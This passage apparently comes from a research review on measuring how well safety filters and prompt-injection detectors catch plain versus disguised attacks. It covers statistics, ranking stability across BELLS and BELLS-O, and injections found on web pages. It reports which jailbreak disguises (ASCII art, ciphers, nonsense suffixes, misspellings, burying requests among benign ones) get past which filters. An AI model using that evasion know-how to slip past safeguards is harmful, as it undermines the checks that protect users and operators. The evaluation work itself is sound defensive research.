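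WildGuardTest mostly avoids this problem. About 46% of its plain prompts are harmful, compared with 43% of its disguised ones, so if a filter had the same error rates on both tiers, its F1 scores would differ by less than a point. This small difference in the share of harmful prompts does not explain the large drops that older filters show between the tiers.

An attack-only tier is the extreme case. With no harmless prompts there can be no false alarms, so precision is always 100% and F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall). A filter that catches only 40% of attacks gets an F1 of 57%, and one that flags every input gets a perfect score. Filters that flag nearly everything can also score well on tests that include harmless prompts. On one public benchmark, Oblakov and colleagues found that three filters scored between 71.7 and 96.0 while flagging at least 97% of the harmless prompts. The best score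 among the filters that didn't flag nearly everything was 67.5.

F1 can also rise on a hard tier because a filter has started flagging more prompts, including harmless ones. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) fine-tunes a guard model to write a short reflection before its verdict. On WildGuardTest's disguised prompts, recall rose from 51.3% to 92.1% and F1 from 0.64 to 0.80, while precision fell from 84.5% to 71.0%. Given the number of prompts in that tier, these figures imply that the false-positive rate on disguised harmless prompts rose from about 7% to 28%. An operator might accept more false positives in exchange for higher recall, but would not learn about the increase from F1.

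### One threshold for every tier

An operator doesn't know in advance whether a prompt is an explicit attack, an evasion or harmless, so the same threshold has to apply to all of them. A benchmark that used the best threshold for each tier would produce results that no one could get in practice.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector's catch rate can vary between attacks at a single threshold. They ran 12 families of jailbreak against detectors that examine the protected model's internal activity. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. With its threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, MTK caught 95.6% of one family and 0.2% of another when guarding Llama 3. In a separate test with 850 harmful requests, it caught 96.9% in one form and 0.7% with an optimised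 string of characters added.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change a hard-tier score. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. A benchmark that allowed slightly more false positives would have reported a 100% detection rate for that family.

The score also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on a curated set of instructions, again aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 but also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. After they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, MTK caught an average of 57.0% of attacks, and 12.5% with a 1% limit.

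Length can cause the same problem if evasions, or the documents that contain them, are longer than explicit attacks. Some filters split a long document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window exceeds the threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) shows that if each window independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document with *N* windows has a 1 − 0.99^*N* chance of being flagged. For a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, that is 98%.

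Even with a stated 1% limit on false positives, a test can overstate how well a detector works. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the researcher chose each detector's threshold on the same harmless inputs used to measure its false-positive rate, and acknowledges that a real operator would have to choose it beforehand. One of the test sets has 585 harmless tool outputs, so a 1% limit allows only five false alarms, and the exact threshold depends on a handful of unusual inputs.

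### Sampling error on a small hard tier

Evasions take work to write, so hard tiers are often small, and recall on a small tier is imprecise. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For recall *p* on *n* attacks, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a filter catches 40 of 100 evasions, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 31% to 50%. If it catches 400 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 37% and 43%.

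The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same interval as Wilson's for middling recalls on a few hundred prompts. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier finds 264 of 300 cases, and the two intervals differ by about half a percentage point at each end. The familiar formula is unreliable on small sets, especially near 0% or 100%, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Oblakov and colleagues' filter caught all 22 prompt injections in a reserved test set. For that result, the familiar formula gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval extends down to 85%.

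Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Hard tiers often contain several disguised versions of the same request, and a filter that misses one version may well miss the others. Suppose the 100 evasions are 20 requests in five disguises each. If the filter always treats the five versions alike, the tier provides only 20 independent results, and the interval around 40% widens to 22–61%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which adjust for how closely results within each group agree. Results on the Russian test's disguised attacks need this correction because the 2,756 attacks come from only 345 original prompts.

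Comparing two filters on the same prompts is more precise than comparing their intervals, because only the prompts on which they disagree matter. McNemar's test, which Young used for overall accuracy, calculates (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of prompts that only the first filter gets right and *c* is the number that only the second gets right. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the first filter catches 50 of 100 evasions and the second catches 40. If the first catches everything the second does plus 10 more, the result is 10²/10 = 10, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the first catches 30 that the second misses, and the second catches 20 that the first misses, the result is 10²/50 = 2, and the first filter's lead could easily be due to chance.

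Young gives a margin of error of about eight points for the 145 new prompts. An even mix would raise their weight from 10% to 50%, which would make that error affect the total much more. Granite Guardian 3.3 would then lead Qwen3Guard by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly six points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The headline ranking depends on the mix, but there are too few new prompts to be confident which model would rank first at 50%.

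### What readers need to reweight a score

A reader can recalculate a headline score for a different mix if the report gives the recall on each tier, the number of attacks and harmless inputs in each, and the false-positive rate at a stated threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend measuring the false-positive rate on traffic like the operator's own. The report should name the harmless data used to set the threshold, since a threshold that limited false positives to 5% on one dataset produced 23.6% on another.

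Filter B catches 90% of explicit attacks and 65% of evasions. If it also flags 1% of harmless inputs, then out of 100,000 inputs that include 50 explicit attacks and 50 evasions, it catches 45 explicit attacks and about 32 evasions, and raises 999 false alarms. Its recall is 77.5%, but only about 7% of the inputs it flags are attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives the same 7% precision for a real detector if one input in a thousand is an injection.

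Even if an operator doesn't know what share of attacks will be evasions, pooled recall must lie between the recalls on the two tiers. That range is 65% to 90% for filter B and 40% to 98% for filter A.

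## Four views of what an easy-tier score shows

Suppose an operator knows only that a filter catches 98% of explicit attacks. Researchers disagree about what that figure shows. It might show a general ability to detect attacks, which should help with evasions too, or only that the test resembled the filter's training data. Some researchers think that no fixed test, easy or hard, can show how well a filter will work against an attacker who keeps revising. The figure could also be useful in itself, because many real attackers don't disguise their attacks.

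### A general ability to detect attacks

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, of the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, published results from the BELLS benchmark in 2025. They argued that misuse detection is one general ability to tell harmful content from harmless content, however convoluted, and not separate skills for moderating content, resisting jailbreaks and spotting injections. To judge the request for a forged doctor's note, a filter has to work out what the user wants. A role-play scene makes that harder, but the task is the same, so a model that understands text well should do well on both tiers.

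Their main evidence is that general language models, asked only whether a prompt was harmful or benign, outperformed specialised filters on the market. They call this a "bitter lesson", after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods tailored to a problem.

The specialised filters' failures are more persuasive than the scores. Most of these filters recognised a harmful question inside a jailbreak template but often missed the same question asked plainly. They also flagged the template when it contained a request for a hot-chocolate recipe. They had learned what jailbreaks look like but had learned little about harm that would carry over from one tier to the other. On this view, a good score on plain requests is encouraging because those requests contain no jailbreak pattern to recognise. It doesn't prove that a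 filter can identify harm in general, though, because a crude filter can catch many plain requests from a few obvious keywords.

The CeSIA researchers ran their tests in early 2025, and the difference between general and specialised systems has since shrunk. In 2026, Waibl and colleagues found that the best of each kind performed about equally well on plain harmful content. This is consistent with a general ability, because many specialised filters are now language models themselves. The CeSIA researchers still expect a sufficiently motivated attacker to find a way around any model, including a capable detector.

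### Resemblance to the training data

Zhuowen Liu, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, and Max Fomin, in *When Benchmarks Lie*, argue that scores depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the filter's training data. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that separates attacks from harmless text, even one unrelated to attacking. Of the 17 datasets for which Fomin reports results, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier trained on such a mixture can learn to treat anything laid out like an office email as harmless and anything laid out like a particular jailbreak collection as an attack. These shortcuts also work on new samples from the same collections, so an ordinary test won't reveal them.

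Fomin's classifiers read the internal activations of language models with up to 27 billion parameters, but still did worse on datasets left out of their training. This poses a difficulty for the idea of a general ability, because a classifier may rely on a shortcut even when the underlying model represents the request well. A defender of the idea could reply that the general models in BELLS were given instructions but no training for the task, so they had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts.

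Liu adds that the relevant resemblance is in the form of the input. A detector trained on an attack as a short prompt may still miss the same words inside a tool's output. If so, a buyer who checks only whether the test's attacks appear in the training data can't rule out the problem or confirm that a filter will cope. The buyer also needs to know what kind of text surrounded those attacks.

If scores mostly reflect resemblance, whether an attack is "easy" or "hard" depends as much on what the filter has seen before as on the attack itself. A plain request in an unfamiliar format may be hard for a filter that easily catches familiar role-play. The 98% figure would then be weak evidence of how the filter handles unfamiliar attacks of any kind, including explicit ones.

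### An attacker who adapts

Both of these arguments concern attacks written before the test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that good results on fixed attacks give a false sense of security, because real attackers adapt to the defence they face. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own data in *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark of web pages containing injections. A fixed benchmark tests each injection exactly as written, whereas an attacker can revise one that fails and try again. When the benchmark's injections were revised, they succeeded far more often against AI agents. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that injection is not a problem to solve once and move on from.

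Recall is an average over a list of attacks, but an attacker may need only one that works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same text again may gain nothing, but someone who learns from each failure can do better than independent attempts would. Recall on a hard tier is also an average over a list, so using harder attacks doesn't fix the mismatch between average recall and an attacker's need for a single success.

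Some writers conclude that filters are the wrong defence for anything valuable. Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security, because one successful attack can expose a user's private data. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues similarly that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software.

This criticism applies more to high scores than to low ones. A filter that misses well-known attacks will also fail against someone who can revise them, so a fixed test can still rule out bad filters. Fomin describes this criticism and the argument about training data as complementary, and warns that a classifier that performs well on new datasets may still fail against attacks designed to evade it. Liu treats the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* as upper bounds for the same reason.

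### Attackers who don't hide

An easy-tier score can be useful without predicting results on evasions if most of the attacks a filter will face are explicit. If 10,000 people each make one plain attempt, a filter that catches 99% of them lets 100 through to the model. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical, though limited, value against some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues designed Prompt Guard 2 partly to stop such attacks. The main disagreement with Willison is over how much harm one successful attack can do, which determines whether 100 successes is a good result or a disaster.

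The best evidence on how many attacks are explicit comes from injections planted on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 99% of these tried to replace the model's task directly, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and headers, which hides them from people but not from a filter that reads the source.

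Between 27% and 47% of these injections had a defensive purpose, such as exposing automated visitors or discouraging AI companies from copying a page. The range is wide because one injection can have several purposes. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. Google's security teams also searched archived web pages and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and instructions to keep AI agents away. They saw little sophistication, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They expect attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

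Chen and colleagues have data closer to what a filter would screen, because they began with pages that a working browser agent had read. They label the wording of 37,095 of their 38,675 injections (96%) as explicit, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealthy. They carried over 6,488 injections from an older benchmark, but even if all 1,580 that aren't explicit came from real pages, at least 95% of the injections from those pages would be explicit. A more serious doubt is that the counts include injections with no specified style, and the three totals don't show how many of those were counted as explicit.

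Explicit wording also doesn't always put an attack in an easy tier. The most common attack type in *BrowseSafe++* is role manipulation (9,672 cases), and some benchmarks would count many of these as evasions. Only 17 injections use encoding. The classification could change which filter an operator should buy. In the earlier example, filter A is better on explicit attacks and filter B is better on evasions, so A is better overall if fewer than 24% of attacks are evasions. If attacks are classified by wording, evasions make up about 4% of the benchmark and A is clearly better. If all role manipulation counts as evasion, they make up at least 25% and B is slightly better.

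All three studies also used search methods that favour explicit injections. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, Google began with popular patterns, and Chen and colleagues used a classifier and 25 text patterns to find candidate pages. An injection disguised well enough to get past a filter could easily get past these searches too.

If a search finds 90% of explicit injections and 30% of disguised ones, and turns up 96 explicit and four disguised, the real numbers would be about 107 and 13, so 11% of injections would be disguised. If the search finds only 5% of disguised injections, the same counts would put the true share at 43%. The studies therefore can't establish that evasions are rare, although they do establish that explicit injections are common.

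There is less evidence about the jailbreaks that users type. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measures the complexity of more than two million real conversations through features such as lexical diversity and how far the text can be compressed. But complexity doesn't reliably show whether a request is disguised, since an encoded request can be short and a plain one can be long-winded.

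The benefit of blocking explicit attacks also depends on how often the model would have complied. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of injections when they received the page as plain text, but compliance was 0.2–1.1% when the page kept its structure. With structured pages, a filter would mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway. By contrast, the unfiltered model in the Jev study answered about two-thirds of AdvBench's openly harmful requests, so a filter with a high easy-tier score would have prevented many harmful answers.

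### Where the views disagree

The four views lead to different expectations about the ranking of filters, the drop in recall from the easy tier to the hard one, and the effect of more training:

| View of the easy-tier score | Ranking of filters | Drop between tiers | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects a general ability | Leaders on the easy tier also lead on the hard tier | Small for capable models, larger for weak ones | Better general understanding helps on both tiers |
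| It reflects resemblance to training data | Carries over only if the same filters' training data resembles both tiers | Large for unfamiliar evasions, but small or even reversed for familiar ones | Helps mainly with similar attacks |
| No fixed test predicts robustness | May carry over to a fixed hard tier, but not reliably to an adapting attacker | Larger against an adapting attacker than on a fixed hard tier | Raises fixed scores more than it improves robustness |
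| It matters in itself | Useful for choosing a filter against casual attackers, even if it doesn't carry over | Could be any size | Worthwhile if the filter blocks more explicit attacks |

The last row makes no forecast about evasions, so no comparison of the two tiers could refute it. Better data on real attacks could, as could evidence that the protected model already refuses nearly everything in the easy tier. The other three views part on four questions that experiments can address:

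1. *Do the leaders on explicit attacks stay leaders on evasions?* Similar rankings on both tiers would fit a general ability. They wouldn't prove it, because the leading filters might simply have had training data that covered both tiers.
2. *Does "hard" just mean unfamiliar?* If so, filters should do badly on unfamiliar plain requests and well on familiar evasions. If a disguise lowers recall even for filters trained on many examples of it, familiarity can't be the whole explanation.
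3. *Do training gains travel?* A filter that learns to understand harmful requests better should improve on attacks it didn't train on. One that learns the look of its training examples should improve mainly on others like them, and may start to flag harmless prompts that share their style.
4. *Can a fixed hard tier stand in for an adapting attacker?* It could still be useful for choosing between filters if those with higher scores also resist revised attacks better, even if every filter's recall falls. If the order changes as well, a high score on the hard tier would be little better than a high score on the easy tier as a guide to which filter will resist a determined attacker.

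## Do filters that lead on explicit attacks also lead on evasions?

Scores on explicit attacks help identify weak filters but don't reliably rank the strong ones. How well the ranking holds for evasions also depends on what the filters were built to detect and how the attacks are disguised. Most of the evidence comes from BELLS and its successor, BELLS-O, because both tested some of the same systems on plain and disguised requests.

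### BELLS in 2025

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, grade each prompt as benign, borderline or harmful, and separate direct requests from jailbreaks. They use 990 direct prompts, 330 at each level. The harmful ones are spread evenly over 11 categories: harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, government decision-making, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

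The benchmark also has more than 5,000 jailbreaks, in three families. Narrative jailbreaks place the request in a story, a role or some other template. Syntactic jailbreaks alter the text itself, for example by encoding it. Generative jailbreaks come from an attacker model that keeps refining its wording. Of the harmful jailbreaks, 3,557 are narrative, 548 are syntactic and only 60 are generative. To keep the narrative ones from dominating the score, the researchers weighted the three families at about 70%, 19% and 11%, so each generative prompt counts about nine times as much as a narrative one.

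The tests, run in early 2025, covered five specialised products and six general language models prompted to label each request harmful or benign. One of the specialised products, NVIDIA's NeMo, was a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt.

| System | Direct requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Direct harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
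| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The headings of the two detection columns are swapped in the paper's main table. CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard* has them the right way round.)

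Eight of the 11 systems caught a larger share of the disguised requests (the "hard" tier) than of the direct ones, although GPT-4's difference is negligible.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It considers every pair of filters and checks whether the same one is ahead in both tiers:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

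The 11 systems form 55 pairs, of which 35 are in the same order in both tiers and 20 are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (35 − 20)/55, or 0.27. If the two rankings were unrelated, tau would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so 0.27 is weak evidence of a relationship. Among the six general models, seven pairs keep their order and eight reverse it.

LLM Guard, an open-source product from Protect AI, shows the largest reversal, ranking last on direct requests and fifth on disguised ones. But CeSIA reports that it also flagged 80% of *harmless* requests in jailbreak form, the same rate as for harmful ones, so it was reacting only to the disguise. Other systems had a milder version of this problem. GPT-4 flagged direct harmful prompts 83 percentage points more often than direct harmless ones, and the difference fell to 54 points when both were disguised. For Lakera it fell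 from 55 points to 12, and for NeMo from 68 to 7.

The overall BELLS score doesn't reflect this. It gives 25% weight to the detection rate on disguised requests, 25% to the detection rate on direct ones, and 50% to the share of harmless prompts allowed through. The harmless prompts are all direct, because the researchers considered the right answer to disguised ones ambiguous. LLM Guard scores 0.70, of which 0.50 comes from never flagging a direct harmless prompt.

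Even the explicit attacks don't fall on one scale of difficulty. DeepSeek V3 caught all the CBRN requests, while Lakera caught 63%. On requests for expert advice, DeepSeek caught one of 30 and Lakera caught 13. Similar reversals appear across the jailbreak families. NeMo caught 98.3% of the syntactic attacks, the best result of any system, but only 25.6% of the generative ones.

### BELLS-O in 2026

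The systems in BELLS are now old, and most of the general models among them have had several successors. Waibl and colleagues published BELLS-O in June 2026 with newer systems and a cleaner design. Its plain tier has 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. For the disguised tier, they applied the same jailbreak techniques to 620 of the harmful requests and 100 of the harmless ones, which produced 6,406 prompts.

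Ten systems took both tests:

| System | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Disguised harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 83.4% | 7.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 74.8% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% | 84.5% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.5% | 83.8% | 10.6% |
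| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 75.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 62.7% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.9% | 70.0% | 6.1% |

Of the 45 pairs, 28 keep their order, 16 reverse it and one is tied on the plain tier. Tau is (28 − 16)/45, which is 0.27 again.

Seven systems caught at least 89% of plain requests, and three caught no more than 74%. In 18 of the 21 pairings between these groups, the system from the upper group also did better on disguised requests. Within the upper group, only eight of the 20 untied pairs kept their order on disguised requests, which is no better than chance. These seven systems scored within four points of one another on plain requests, and each score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the plain scores barely distinguish them.

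Subtracting each system's false-positive rate from its recall in both tiers lowers tau further, to 0.13. By this measure, Ministral 3B drops from joint second on plain requests to ninth on disguised ones, ahead of only Lakera, because it flags two in five harmless disguised requests.

Some of the plain scores depend on how the researchers set up the models. They gave every general model the same very short instruction. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on this tier by ten points and lowered GPT-5.2's. The position of gpt-oss-20b is also doubtful, because it gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the plain prompts and the researchers left those out.

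The larger gap is that Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised system only on its main job, so none of the guard models that did well on plain requests were tested on jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on plain requests, 94.9%, but BELLS-O can't show whether it would keep its lead on jailbreaks. It lost its lead in Young's study when the prompts were new instead of public.

### Recall by type of disguise

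The 6,406 disguised prompts fall into nine groups. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests caught, then the share of harmless requests flagged. The medians cover 14 general models and five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks or injections (Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, PIGuard and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2).

| Disguise | General models, median | Dedicated detectors, median | GPT-5.2 | PIGuard |
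|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 91% / 2% | 55% / 43% | 94% / 0% | 80% / 79% |
| Rarely used languages | 80% / 0% | 17% / 8% | 89% / 1% | 17% / 8% |
| Structured formats | 96% / 44% | 89% / 82% | 97% / 48% | 100% / 100% |
| ASCII art | 10% / 1% | 43% / 44% | 12% / 0% | 90% / 88% |
| Broken-up words | 91% / 1% | 38% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 39% / 51% |
| Nonsense suffix | 91% / 0% | 10% / 4% | 95% / 0% | 49% / 44% |
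| Role-play and social pressure | 86% / 17% | 71% / 70% | 95% / 19% | 91% / 94% |
| Harmless examples first | 92% / 1% | 6% / 1% | 93% / 1% | 6% / 1% |
| Buried among harmless questions | 89% / 1% | 7% / 5% | 93% / 1% | 7% / 5% |

GPT-5.2 caught more than 90% of attacks in seven of the nine groups and 88.8% of those in rarely used languages, but only 11.6% of requests drawn as ASCII art, where the letters are pictures made of keyboard characters. All 14 general models did worst on ASCII art. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most of these requests, at 44%, but also flagged a third of the harmless versions.

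PIGuard flags 90% of harmful requests drawn as ASCII art, but it also flags 88% of harmless requests drawn the same way, so its flags barely distinguish the two. These two rates are within 12 percentage points of each other in all nine groups, and in two groups PIGuard flags harmless requests more often than harmful ones. LLM Guard flags every ASCII-art prompt, harmful or not.

PIGuard performs well on prompt injections, which it is built to detect. On two sets of them, it caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. BELLS-O counts a harmless question in a jailbreak template as harmless, but an operator who wants to block the template itself would count many of PIGuard's false positives as correct. The general models would look worse under that policy, because they let most such prompts through.

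The same check makes the general models' results somewhat less impressive. GPT-5.2 caught 97% of attacks in structured formats but also flagged 48% of the harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99.5% of encoded attacks, the highest figure of any system, but flagged 91.9% of harmless encoded text.

The ranking of the general models also changes with the disguise. GPT-5 mini caught 29% of encoded requests and Ministral 3B caught 78%, but when the request was buried among harmless questions, GPT-5 mini caught 76% and Ministral 3B caught 49%. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models and found that the newer or larger one usually raised fewer false alarms but seldom caught more attacks. Averaged over four datasets, for example, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks and GPT-5.2 caught 90.5%. This counts against the idea that recall simply improves with general ability.

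One of those four datasets contains jailbreaks that people had posted online. Four of the five dedicated detectors beat every general model on it. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of the posted jailbreaks, and GPT-5.2 caught 84.2%. On BELLS-O's own disguised requests, Prompt Guard 2 caught about 18% and GPT-5.2 again caught 84%. The rankings on these two sets of jailbreaks have a tau of only 0.08 across all 19 systems, and 0.42 across the 14 general models. Researchers would call both sets "hard tiers", but a buyer choosing a dedicated detector would reach opposite conclusions from them.

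### One technique, two, or more

BELLS-O also includes 9,069 prompts that combine techniques from a separate library. Section by section of that library, the researchers used one technique, a pair, or three or more. The cells again give recall, then the false-positive rate:

| | One technique | Two techniques | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, median | 85% / 3% | 89% / 6% | 89% / 23% |
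| Dedicated detectors, median | 59% / 52% | 64% / 58% | 79% / 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% / 1% | 94% / 4% | 97% / 16% |
| PIGuard | 68% / 70% | 83% / 86% | 95% / 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 40% / 44% | 52% / 46% | 64% / 62% |

Adding more techniques made the attacks slightly easier for most filters to catch, but also made harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones. GPT-5.2's recall rose by five points from the first column to the last, while its false-positive rate rose by 15 points.

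The ranking of filters by recall is fairly stable between prompts that use one technique and prompts that use three or more, unlike the ranking between plain and disguised requests. Of the 171 pairs of filters, 151 keep their order and 20 reverse it, for a tau of 0.77. PIGuard accounts for half of the reversals because it goes from flagging most prompts to flagging nearly all of them. But both tiers consist of disguised prompts from the same library, so the high tau doesn't show that results on plain requests would predict results on either tier.

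The percentages are also less reliable than one would expect from 9,069 prompts, because all the attacks are versions of ten harmful requests and all the harmless prompts are versions of a single sentence. A different harmless sentence could produce quite different false-positive rates.

### The same 100 requests in three forms

BELLS-O covers language models and trained text classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a wider range of mechanisms on 100 harmful requests. Each request appeared plainly, with a nonsense suffix, and as an evasion in fluent English produced by an automated search. The filters protected Vicuna, an older chat model with little safety training:

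| Filter | Plain | Nonsense suffix | Fluent evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Unusual-character filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The guard model performed similarly across all three tiers. The middle-layer probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, was a close second on plain requests, blocking 89% of them, but it blocked none of the fluent evasions. The likelihood filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, blocked every prompt with a nonsense suffix. It let through all 100 plain requests because they were written in ordinary English.

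If the plain requests are the easy tier, the likelihood filter is joint last on that tier. It ranks first on the hard tier if that tier is the suffixes, but joint last again if it is the fluent evasions. The filter is the same in both cases, but it detects one property of text, so its score depends on whether the attacks have that property.

A probe's result also depends on the model it is attached to. On Llama 2, which had more safety training, the middle-layer probe blocked 94% of plain requests, up only five points, and 49% of fluent evasions, up from zero.

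The guard model's consistency has limits. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how often attacks got harmful answers out of Vicuna with the guard in place. Fluent evasions succeeded 3% of the time, but evasions found with a second search method succeeded 19% of the time and took about a thirtieth of the effort. The guard also increased refusals of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, from eight of 100 for Vicuna alone to 26. The middle-layer probe did the same, even though the researchers had set its threshold to block only 1% of a separate collection of everyday instructions.

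### Guard models and misspelt requests

The ranking carries over much better among guard models when the disguise is mild. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, gave 100 unsafe requests to 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral 7B, first as written and then with typing errors in the important words. They counted a request as missed if a filter failed on any of several kinds of error. Of the 105 pairs of models, 82 keep their order, 13 reverse it and ten are tied. Tau, adjusted for ties, is 0.69 and hardly changes without IBM's four Granite Guardian models, which were nearly perfect on both versions.

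But the easy-tier score was a poor guide to the *level* of the hard-tier one. These three models all missed very few requests as written:

| Guard model | Missed as written | Missed with the worst typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% |

The Granite models were robust, but they also often flagged misspelt *harmless* prompts, which the other models didn't. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the Granite models had learned to treat certain kinds of odd spelling as unsafe.

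Filters differ less in how well they catch strongly disguised attacks, which leaves less to rank. Ciphers reliably got past all 15 models, so even a perfect ranking on plain requests would not have helped in choosing one. The general models in BELLS-O, by contrast, caught a median of 91% of encoded requests with few false alarms. Encoded requests were close to impossible for the guard models of early 2025 to catch, but fairly easy for most large general models a year later, though these still had difficulty with ASCII art.

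### Injection detectors on different test sets

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* also reports reversals, caused partly by the harmless prompts. The study scores detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless inputs. On new samples from the training collections, a simple classifier based on which words occur scored 0.60, the lowest of the detectors trained for the study, while the best scored 0.95. On a test that paired injections with harmless prompts full of suspicious words, the word-based classifier came first, with 0.81.

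LLM Guard, by contrast, scored 0.72 on a standard injection benchmark, almost level with the best detector there, and had the highest recall of those compared at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). On the test with harmless prompts that look suspicious, it scored 0.45, and its recall at 1% FPR was zero.

The two tests also draw their attacks from different collections, so neither is simply a harder version of the other. Which filter does best also depends on the measure. At a 5% false-positive rate on the test with suspicious-looking prompts, a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa caught an average of 60% of attacks and the word-based classifier caught 54%. DeBERTa's figure varied so much across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points, that a fourth run could easily reverse the order. LLM Guard's drop is too large to be explained by that kind of variation, and a buyer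 who tested it only on the standard benchmark would have had no warning of it.

### Is difficulty a single scale?

Which kind of attack is easiest to catch can depend on the filter. The middle-layer probe catches far more plain requests than suffix attacks, while the likelihood filter catches all the suffix attacks and no plain requests. These two results are enough to rule out a single scale of difficulty as a general rule. On such a scale, the same kinds of attack would be easiest for every filter to catch, and the same filters would lead on all of them, apart from chance.

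A single scale could still be a fair approximation for filters of one type. The values of tau vary widely:

| Rankings compared | Filters | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest: plain and disguised, by F1 | 7, mostly guard models | 0.71 |
| Bassani and Sanchez: as written and misspelt | 15, mostly guard models | 0.69 |
| BELLS: direct and disguised | 11, mixed | 0.27 |
| BELLS-O: plain and its own disguised requests | 10, nine of them general models | 0.27 |
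| BELLS-O: plain and jailbreaks posted online | The same 10 | 0.44 |
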